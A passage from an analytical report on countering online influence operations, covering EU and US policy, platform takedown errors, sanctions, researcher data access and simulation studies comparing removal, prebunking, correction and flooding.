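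DiResta (2026), in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, answers this with the partnership's own records. The partnership handled 639 cases, of which the GEC submitted 15. Thirteen of those 15 named foreign state media or their proxies, and the partnership raised only nine of the 15 with technology companies. Of the web addresses the partnership reported from all sources, platforms took no detectable action on 65%, labelled 21% and removed 13%. Most removals were for straightforward violations such as phishing and fake official accounts.

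DiResta helped lead the partnership and so has an interest in defending it, but a congressional committee hostile to it published the GEC cases in 2023. The cases are strong evidence against the claim of mass censorship, though they do not refute the stricter principle that officials should never report citizens' lawful speech. In one case, a GEC analyst looking for foreign amplification passed on tweets about leaked video calls among left-wing activists and federal employees. The analyst noted that possible links to Americans ruled out any further investigation. Under the stricter principle, the analyst should not have sent the tip.

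American courts have not found that the alleged scheme existed. A federal appeals court found "no indication" that GEC officials had flagged specific content for censorship. In 2026, another court dismissed a lawsuit against the partnership's researchers after years of evidence-gathering. In 2024, the Supreme Court threw out the best-known case about government pressure on platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not rule on how much pressure the law allows.

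### How often removal catches real users

In 2018, Facebook deleted the event page for a protest in Washington against a white supremacist rally, because a Page with fake administrators had created it. This is the clearest known case of a network takedown that silenced real activists. Real local groups were organising the protest by then, and Gizmodo (2018) reports that Facebook counted five "legitimate Pages" among those involved. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that Facebook gave the activists no chance to show that the protest had become real. Facebook could have removed the fake Page and transferred the event to one of the legitimate Pages, which would have ended the deception without erasing the activists' work.

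Nobody appears to publish an error rate for network takedowns. Meta does estimate mistakes in its enforcement more generally. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes a calculation that amounts to

Mistaken actions = total actions × (1 − precision)

Precision is the share of actions that reviewers find to be correct. Meta calculates it separately for each type of violation and combines the results. If it has too few samples for one type, it uses the precision of a broader category. That is reasonable for a company-wide total, but it can hide errors in rare actions such as influence takedowns. If five of the 100 accounts removed in a network takedown belonged to real people, the error rate would be 5%, but those five would not visibly change the figures for a quarter in which a billion fake accounts were removed.

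The general error rate is probably a poor guide as well. In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that one or two of every ten recent content removals may have been mistakes. Most of those came from routine moderation. Expert investigators who spend weeks on one network should do better, although the 2018 case shows they can correctly identify a fake account and still remove too much around it.

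Automated systems cause a different kind of error. On 17 October 2026, during nationwide protests against President Trump, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the organisers, No Kings, for about 90 minutes. The group could not post again until after 5 p.m., about three and a half hours after the suspension began. Legum reports that Meta first blamed very frequent posting, but No Kings said it had posted only a handful of times in the previous day. Meta then said its security systems had reacted to a tool, based on the AI model Claude, that was reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. In September, Instagram had also suspended Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, and Meta called that a mistake too.

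Legum selected these cases because they affected Trump's critics, so they do not prove political bias, but they do show that a short mistake can do lasting damage. A successful appeal two days later would have come too late to help No Kings on the afternoon of its protest.

Appeals also give a biased count of mistaken removals. Some real users never appeal, while a determined operator may appeal every removal. An independent audit would be better. If reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen accounts from a large takedown and found no real users, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the removals were mistaken. For a network of 35 accounts, they could check every one.

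### What the EU can do

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess the risks these services create for elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission supervises them, alongside a regulator in each member state called a Digital Services Coordinator.

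The DSA gives the Commission power over platforms rather than over the people who run influence operations. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission first issues preliminary findings, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply. The Commission may then issue a final decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) shows how long enforcement can take. On 3 December 2026, 31 months after opening its investigation, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. By comparison, Doppelganger's 2026 advertising campaign targeting Hungary's election lasted less than three months. The Meta case concerns fraud, but a remedy could also hinder influence operations. The Commission criticised Meta for doing too little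 about fake accounts that post large numbers of advertisements, and suggested that it verify advertisers' identities.

National regulators may be no quicker to act. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that before Spain's general election on 29 November 2026, the country's Digital Services Coordinator lacked the powers to press platforms to respond. Unfounded claims of electoral fraud made up a quarter of the disinformation that fact-checkers debunked around the vote.

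Critics fear that large fines encourage platforms to remove lawful speech to be safe. Semafor's *Undersecretary Sarah Rogers on free speech, Europe’s tech crackdown, and the internet* (2026) describes how Rogers has confronted European governments over the DSA. The DSA has some protections against excessive removal. Platforms must give users reasons for a removal and handle their complaints, and users can take a dispute to an independent body. But a platform risks a large fine if it does too little about a systemic risk, and a single user it wrongly removes can seldom cause it much trouble.

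### Sanctions and the deterrence playbook

The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, published a "deterrence playbook" in March 2026 that targets the operators themselves. The table summarises how the EEAS expects three of its tools to affect the different parts of an operation.

| Tool | People and companies behind it | Accounts and infrastructure | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Asset freezes and travel bans | Denial of hosting, advertising and other services | Indirect effects only |
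| Law enforcement, if someone has broken the law | Arrests and prosecutions | Seizure of servers and devices | Orders to remove illegal content |
| Digital regulation, including the DSA | No power over them | Account suspensions and advertising disclosure | Labels, reduced reach and removal of illegal content |

The fourth tool is "resilience", which includes public exposure and media literacy. The EEAS says exposure can damage an operator's reputation and drive away advertisers, but does not stop operations by itself.

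Sanctions require unanimous agreement among the EU's member states and enough evidence to name someone. By early 2026, the EU had used three sanctions regimes to list more than 200 people and organisations for manipulating information. One of them is the Social Design Agency, the Russian company behind Doppelganger. The EU sanctioned the agency in 2023, but the EEAS estimates that its network of invented media brands still published about 15 articles a week in 2025. Travel bans have little effect on people who don't plan to visit the EU, though sanctions may have made it harder for the agency to buy services in Europe. The EEAS wants the EU to list more of the intermediaries who sell such services, and to enforce existing listings better.

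Sanctions can stop people from hearing speakers who do not hide their identity, although the EEAS says that sanctions do not regulate content. In 2022, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in its member states, and an EU court upheld the ban on RT's French channel. More recently, according to EU DisinfoLab, France's media regulator ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block the accounts of sanctioned Russian media and public figures. The platforms had ignored earlier letters or only stopped the accounts from earning money.

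The EU justifies its measures against outlets such as RT by arguing that they are instruments of Russia's war against Ukraine. The case for removing fake accounts does not justify these measures, because a reader of RT can know who is speaking. Someone could reasonably support removing Doppelganger's accounts but oppose blocking RT's.

### What the United States closed

American capacity shrank quickly between 2024 and 2025.

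| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Stanford winds down the Stanford Internet Observatory's work |
| December 2024 | The GEC closes after Congress declines to extend it |
| January 2025 | Meta announces the end of its US fact-checking programme |
| February 2025 | The attorney general disbands the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force |
| April 2025 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closes the office that replaced the GEC |

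AllSides' *Rubio shuts State Dept. foreign disinformation office, citing censorship* (2025) reports that Rubio said he closed the office because it had spent millions of dollars to "silence and censor the voices of Americans". DiResta blames political pressure for the end of the Stanford observatory. Stanford denied this at the time and said its founding grants were running out.

Several of these institutions mainly produced counter-speech. Meta's fact-checkers wrote corrections, the GEC exposed foreign propaganda, and the observatory published research. The fact-checks were not purely speech, because they could lead Meta to show a post to fewer people. Meta has since replaced them with Community Notes. The campaign against censorship reduced the number of people who could work on either removal or exposure, rather than simply moving resources from one to the other. Platforms kept their power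 to delete accounts.

Losing the FBI's task force hurts removal in particular because the task force could give platforms intelligence they lack, such as who pays a network's staff. People who distrust such contacts see them as a channel for improper pressure. One compromise would be to publish every tip and the platform's response after a delay, so that the public could check whether officials had reported foreign operators or domestic critics.

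In 2026 the government began to rebuild some of this capacity. FDD (2026) describes a leaked State Department cable as a sign that the United States will take a more active role against foreign information warfare. In late August, a department contractor advertised for a researcher to analyse foreign propaganda, map networks of fake accounts and work with universities. DiResta notes that this work is much like what the government had condemned.

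Rogers also wants to expand official broadcasting. She told the Senate in July that, if confirmed as head of the agency that oversees Voice of America, she would use short videos, podcasts and group chats to reach audiences (Rogers 2026, *Statement of Sarah Rogers*). She also promised to restore the research that measures whether people are watching. Openly American broadcasts to Cuba are a form of counter-speech, but they do not tell American voters which accounts are fake.

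The US government has tried to keep some foreign researchers out. In December 2025, it announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* describes a lawsuit against a wider policy that threatens foreign researchers, fact-checkers and platform safety staff with visa refusals or deportation for their work. The institute, which helped bring the case, says that some researchers have curtailed their work or stopped speaking publicly. Frightening fact-checkers into silence is hard to reconcile with a preference for counter-speech. A federal court suspended the policy in July 2026, and in November it clarified that the suspension covered a provision the two sides had disputed.

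### Why data access matters to both sides

Researchers have also lost much of the data they need. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and stopped giving outside researchers posts from the networks it removed. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Platforms also share less information with one another. DiResta notes that nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report on the Chinese data-centre campaign and X's announcement about it.

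Removal works less well because outsiders can no longer easily find accounts a platform has missed or follow an operation across platforms. They also cannot check whether a takedown removed real people's accounts. If a platform wrongly treats an activist as part of a foreign network, there may be no independent expert who can examine the evidence.

Counter-speech is less effective when defenders cannot see what is spreading. Without data on reach, a fact-checker may ignore a forged document that has reached 500,000 people, or publicise a claim that almost nobody has seen. Exposing an operation leaves judgement to the public only if the public gets enough information to judge, and X's August announcement did not provide enough.

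The DSA offers a partial remedy by requiring large platforms to let qualifying researchers study public data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by national regulators can also request non-public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. These rights cover research into risks within the EU, so someone studying a campaign aimed only at Bolivia or the United States may not qualify.

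Wider access would also carry a risk, because an archive of removed accounts may contain posts by people whom the platform removed by mistake. Twitter used to reduce this risk by hiding the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers in its public archives and giving fuller data to approved researchers. Other platforms could do the same and give users time to appeal before publishing anything.

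## How the responses combine as output grows

Researchers usually test one response at a time, on different platforms and with different measures of success. A platform choosing between more investigators and more warning videos therefore can't directly compare the published results. Simulations can compare several responses on one scale, but their results depend on the researchers' assumptions.

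### Removal, slowed sharing, bans and nudges

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 454 bursts of Twitter activity around false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election, about 10.5 million posts in all. The researchers adapted a model from research on disease super-spreaders. In the model, each story has a level of virality, v. Every five minutes v decays, then rises with the follower counts of the accounts that have just posted. The expected number of new posts is e^(α + βv), with α and β estimated separately for each burst. The researchers then reran the bursts in the model with different responses applied.

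| Response | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything about a story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything about a story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Cut a story's virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Nudge everyone into sharing 10% less | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| A modest combination | 53.3% |
| A stronger combination | 63.0% |

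The modest combination used the 10% nudge, kept earlier bans in place, and applied the three-strikes rule to verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. It slowed the spread of only 5% of stories, starting after two hours, and later removed a fifth of those. Slowing and removing these stories could have cut the total by only about 5% on average, so the nudge and the bans must account for most of the reduction. A 10% effect is also optimistic for a nudge, since in Facebook's large trial of accuracy reminders, the share of users who shared misinformation again fell by only 2.6%.

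Slowing a story by cutting its virality, v, by 10% looks almost as effective as removing it. But that corresponds to a much larger cut in audience, because the model calculates v from the logarithm of follower counts. If the accounts posting about a story have a million followers between them, cutting v by 10% has the same effect as cutting that audience to about 250,000.

The figure for bans is uncertain for a different reason. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that removing 1,504 accounts, which had disappeared from Twitter by early 2021, would have reduced posts by 30%, but their interval for that estimate is 10.2% to 22.7%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong.

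The model also leaves out who follows whom, because Twitter's ranking of posts hid the routes by which stories travelled, though it does include follower counts. It counts every post about a false story, including replies that refute it, so it cannot be used to study correction.

In a more recent simulation, *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) also model the social network. They fitted the simulation to about 820,000 Italian tweets and retweets about Covid-19 vaccines, then banned the five accounts that a ranking method identified as the worst spreaders. Deleting those accounts' later activity from a finished simulation reduced the low-quality share of posts by 7.5 percentage points. Banning them while the simulation was still running reduced it by only 5.9 points, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality sources instead. Most estimates simply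 subtract banned accounts from old data, so they are likely to overstate the effect of bans.

Choosing the right accounts mattered more than this adjustment. A common way to find coordination is to identify accounts with similar resharing habits. Removing the five accounts chosen this way achieved only 0.4 points, and the method did almost as badly on the real data. The coordinated accounts in that debate were evidently not the ones whose low-quality posts people reshared.

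### What people see and what they choose to share

Pisani and colleagues compare prebunking and accuracy prompts with a change to the feed itself. Their Exposure-Engagement model covers Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022 and has two stages. The exposure stage estimates how many posts each user sees and how those views are divided among politicians, parties and news outlets, which the researchers call leaders. The engagement stage estimates how likely the user is to retweet what they see:

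Expected retweets = posts viewed × leader's share of views × chance of a retweet

A leader's share of views depends on how often the leader posts and on what similar users retweeted the month before. The chance that a user retweets a leader's post is the fraction of that leader's posts the user retweeted the previous month, raised to a power δ. Because the fraction is below one, a higher δ means fewer retweets. In 54 of 55 months, the fitted model predicted the next month better than assuming no change did.

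To simulate prebunking, the researchers raised δ for sources that fact-checkers had listed as unreliable. They took the strongest effect from the YouTube trial of inoculation videos, 0.13 on a scale for differences between proportions (Cohen's h), and converted it into a lower chance of retweeting:

New chance = sin²(arcsin √p − 0.13/2)

If the original average chance, p, is 10%, prebunking lowers it to about 6.4%. For accuracy prompts, p is multiplied by 0.9, which gives 9%.

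The model converts the YouTube trial's result in a way that favors prebunking. The trial measured whether people could name a manipulation technique, and the model treats this as a drop of more than a third in sharing, which it assumes lasts a month. The Twitter campaigns that measured actual sharing detected no change, though they could have missed a small one.

Prebunking everyone reduced users' retweets by only 1.6 a month on average, and accuracy prompts reduced them by 0.3. Neither changed how far audiences were segregated into separate camps. A chronological feed reduced retweets by about as much as prebunking, but it also reduced segregation in every simulation. Even when only a tenth of users had the new feed, segregation fell in 86% of simulations.

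The feed had a larger effect partly because it changed what people saw from every leader, while prebunking and prompts affected only unreliable leaders. It also removed a feedback loop in which people saw more of whatever similar users had already shared. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* likewise suggests that changing systems may curb misinformation more than changing individuals, but that individual measures pose fewer problems for free expression.

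A feed that reduces segregation does not necessarily reduce manipulation, and a chronological feed could make high output more rewarding. Views are proportional to posts in a chronological feed but grow more slowly than posts in the fitted model. If an account that supplies 1% of the posts in someone's feed starts publishing ten times as much, its share rises to about 9% in a chronological feed, but to only 3% if visibility grows with the square root of output. Pisani and colleagues also tried a feed that rewarded frequent posting less and gave more weight to dissimilar users. It increased retweets and slightly reduced segregation, so a platform might be able to discourage flooding without losing engagement.

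However, the model describes the audiences of public figures and news outlets, and covert networks work differently. It includes only users who retweeted these leaders every month, and no user can start retweeting a leader they ignored the month before. A new fake account could therefore never gain an audience in the model. The researchers leave the removal of bots to future work.

### Warnings, trusted messengers and corrections

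Boots (2026), in *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation*, compares forms of counter-speech against a false claim about a company, using simulations of 1,000 people each. With no response, an average of 82% believed the claim at its peak. Prebunking alone reduced this to 79%, corrections from trusted third parties to 49%, and the company's own correction, issued once the claim had spread, to 35%. Combining all three reduced it to 24%.

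The combined response succeeded largely because of the model's assumptions. It used more resources than any single response and began correcting earlier than the company did on its own. The model also assumes that trusted messengers have a stronger effect on people who trust them, so its results are not evidence that they do. Prebunking's poor result depends on how many people received it and how much it protected them, and Boots chose both values without fitting them to data.

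In the simulation, the company's correction lowered the peak further than trusted third parties did, but 38% of the people it corrected later believed the claim again, compared with 7% for the third parties. Whether or not those figures are realistic, a defender who measures only the peak could choose a response that doesn't last. The simulation used five runs per condition and a single unchanging claim, so it doesn't show how either response would work against an operator who can invent hundreds of claims.

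### Ten times the output, then ten times the accounts

None of these simulations tests what happens when an operation grows, but the cost formula can provide a starting point. Suppose an operation has 1,000 accounts that cost ten cents each and together publish 20,000 model-written posts. It first increases its output tenfold without adding accounts or spending more on reach. It then buys ten times as many accounts and spreads the larger output among them.

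| | At the start | Ten times the output | Ten times the accounts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts | 20,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Operator's cost | $120 | $300 | $1,200 |
| Extra cost to the operator of a $1 check on each account | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Defenders' cost to match every post with a reviewed one | $3,600 | $36,000 | $36,000 |

An influence operation's readership grows more slowly than its output. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a simulator of influence campaigns, where a post can affect simulated people only once they can see it. If views grow with the square root of output, an operation that posts ten times as much gets about 3.2 times as many views, and each post gets about a third as many as before.

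Extra output can still matter because it gives the operator more chances at a rare success. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a politician or celebrity will repeat any given invented story. With 100 stories, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. With 1,000, it is 63%.

#### Removal and bans from AI services

The first change doesn't increase the number of accounts platforms have to find, and accounts that post ten times as often should be easier to notice. But if platforms take just as long to remove them, the operator's cost per post falls from 0.6 cents to 0.15 cents.

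As the number of accounts grows, the work of removing them depends on how they are connected. An investigator who finds one shared server may be able to remove 10,000 accounts almost as easily as 1,000. If the operator has split them into 100 unconnected groups, the platform may need 100 investigations. If 2% of the removed accounts belong to real people, increasing removals from 1,000 to 10,000 also increases the number of people wrongly silenced from 20 to 200. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* proposes continuous detection, as well as tests with simulated swarms before elections.

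The size of the audience matters as well as the number of accounts. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) models a network in which bots push low-quality posts. Quality fell abruptly once people followed about 1% of the bots, and beyond that point the attractiveness of the posts made little difference. Ten thousand accounts that nobody follows would do little in this model, so platforms should first remove accounts that have real followers.

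Banning an operator costs an AI company about the same however many posts the operator generates, and bulk requests may make the operator easier to spot. But generating all 200,000 posts costs only $200, and simple posts are the easiest work to move to an open-weight model.

#### Prebunking, correction and exposure

More output from an operation doesn't require more prebunking if the operation uses the same techniques on the same people. The defender needs to do more prebunking if new accounts reach new audiences, or if the campaign lasts long enough for people to forget what they were taught.

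When only a few people can be prebunked, it is best to choose well-connected ones. In simulations on two Twitter networks of about 31,000 and 76,000 users, Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues (2025) found in *Network Prebunking Problem* that prebunking up to 200 randomly chosen people failed to suppress misinformation. Selecting people by their position in the network and their susceptibility worked better, but that method requires some idea of where the false claim will start, and an operator with ten times as many accounts can start it in more places.

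Correction takes more work when more claims reach a wide audience. If an operation's extra posts reword one claim, software can match them to an existing correction. If they contain 1,000 different stories instead of 100, and one in 1,000 spreads widely, fact-checkers will have an average of one story to investigate instead of a tenth of one. That is manageable if they can ignore the other 999. Extra accounts are a separate problem because the operator can use them to rate accurate notes as unhelpful.

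Researchers also disagree about how well corrections change beliefs on some subjects. Chan and Albarracin's meta-analysis of 75 studies found that corrections of false claims about science had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) challenged that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) published a reply.

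One public report can expose an operation of any size. But investigators need more time to link 10,000 accounts than to link a few, and reporting a large number of accounts can make the operation sound more influential than it was.

#### Flooding and friction

Flooding is the only response whose cost must rise with every post the operator publishes. If the operator publishes ten times as much, defenders must do the same to keep their share of attention. At 18 cents to review each post, that costs defenders an extra $32,400, while the operator pays an extra $180. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* also questions whether supplying less false information and more accurate information would solve the problem at all. A single good page can still help in a data void.

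Account checks, by contrast, add nothing to the operator's costs when only output rises, but add ten times as much when the number of accounts rises tenfold. A limit on posts per account would therefore help by forcing an operator who wants more output to buy more accounts. Capping each account at 20 posts would raise the cost of the larger output from $300 to $1,200, or to $11,200 with a $1 check. A lifetime cap that low would be absurd for real users, but a daily limit that few people reach could have a similar effect on bulk accounts.

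Sharing friction costs depend on how often real people share, so neither change matters unless a story breaks out.

| Response | Acts on | What drives its cost | How operators adapt | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Accounts and their followers | The number of unconnected groups to investigate | Buy new accounts, separate them better or change platform | Fair for prominent accounts; weak for covert networks, since platforms choose what to disclose |
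| Bans from AI services | Writing, planning and automation | Monitoring customers | Use another provider or an open-weight model | Weak; mostly the companies' own case reports |
| Prebunking | People's ability to recognise manipulation | The number of people to reach and how soon they forget | Use other techniques, selective truths or fake consensus | Good for recognition, weak for sharing |
| Correction | Specific claims | The number of claims that find an audience | Invent new claims or mark down accurate notes | Good for reduced reposting; mixed for lasting belief |
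| Exposure | Trust in the source | Investigation and access to data | Change identity or boast about the publicity | Weak; few direct tests |
| Flooding | Shares of attention | The operator's output and the price of checking facts | Publish more | Weak, except where reliable content is scarce |
| Account and advertising checks | The price of accounts and paid reach | The number of honest users who must pass them | Buy verified accounts or hire local people | Good for prices, weak for effects on operations |
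| Sharing limits and prompts | Spread by real people | The number of honest shares delayed | Use screenshots, copied text or other platforms | Large trials of prompts with small effects; weaker for limits |

Operators may not want to increase output. Players in a competitive simulation described in *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) moved from subtle influence to high-volume spam because it earned more engagement rewards, but pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026. An operator who spends the savings on better personas would put more pressure on removal and much less on flooding.

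### Where responses help each other

Slowing or removing a story's early promoters gives fact-checkers time to work. By the earlier estimate, a note that appears after nine hours prevents about 23% of a post's reposts. If friction raised the half-life of those reposts from 6.25 hours to 12.5, the same note would prevent about 38%. Removing fake accounts can also protect corrections, since the removed accounts can no longer rate them.

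Account friction makes removal last longer. Replacing 10,000 accounts costs $1,000 at ten cents each, or $11,000 if a check adds a dollar to each account. Removal also makes the check more effective, because an operator whose accounts survive pays for it only once. If platforms removed all 10,000 accounts every month, replacing them would cost $132,000 a year. This assumes that the check can't be passed in bulk, but many phone checks can.

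These combinations are plausible, but researchers have tested few of them on real platforms. Fujimoto, Tanaka and Inuzuka say in *Joint Effect of Accuracy Nudge and Warning Label Interventions* that little is known about how well even simple measures, such as an accuracy nudge and a warning label, work together.

### Where they get in each other's way

General warnings can weaken other forms of counter-speech by making people doubt accurate content. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found that the interventions they tested reduced belief in false claims but also in true ones. Because people see far more true content than false, even a small rise in suspicion can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose someone sees 98 true posts and two false ones. If a warning leads them to reject one more false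 post but also 3% of the true ones, they will be wrong about roughly two more posts overall. The same suspicion may lead people to reject corrections.

This result is not inevitable. Simchon and colleagues found that inoculation games and videos did not make people more sceptical in general. A defender can test a warning on both true and false posts before paying to show it to millions of people.

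Flooding can make investigation harder. A health agency that posts thousands of similar messages through dozens of partners creates the same patterns of repetition and timing that investigators look for. *On Capturing the Narrative* warns that operations can hide among other activity when automated personas become hard to tell from real ones. Publishing from a few named accounts avoids most of this problem.

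Removal can also destroy the evidence needed to expose a campaign. Olejnik and colleagues note that important signs of a campaign may become clear only after it has unfolded. Investigators could attribute the leaked UK trade papers to Secondary Infektion because they had kept records of its earlier failures. If platforms had deleted those posts without saving copies, the later forensic comparison would have been much harder. Platforms can avoid this loss by taking accounts offline while keeping their posts, connections and technical records for vetted researchers.
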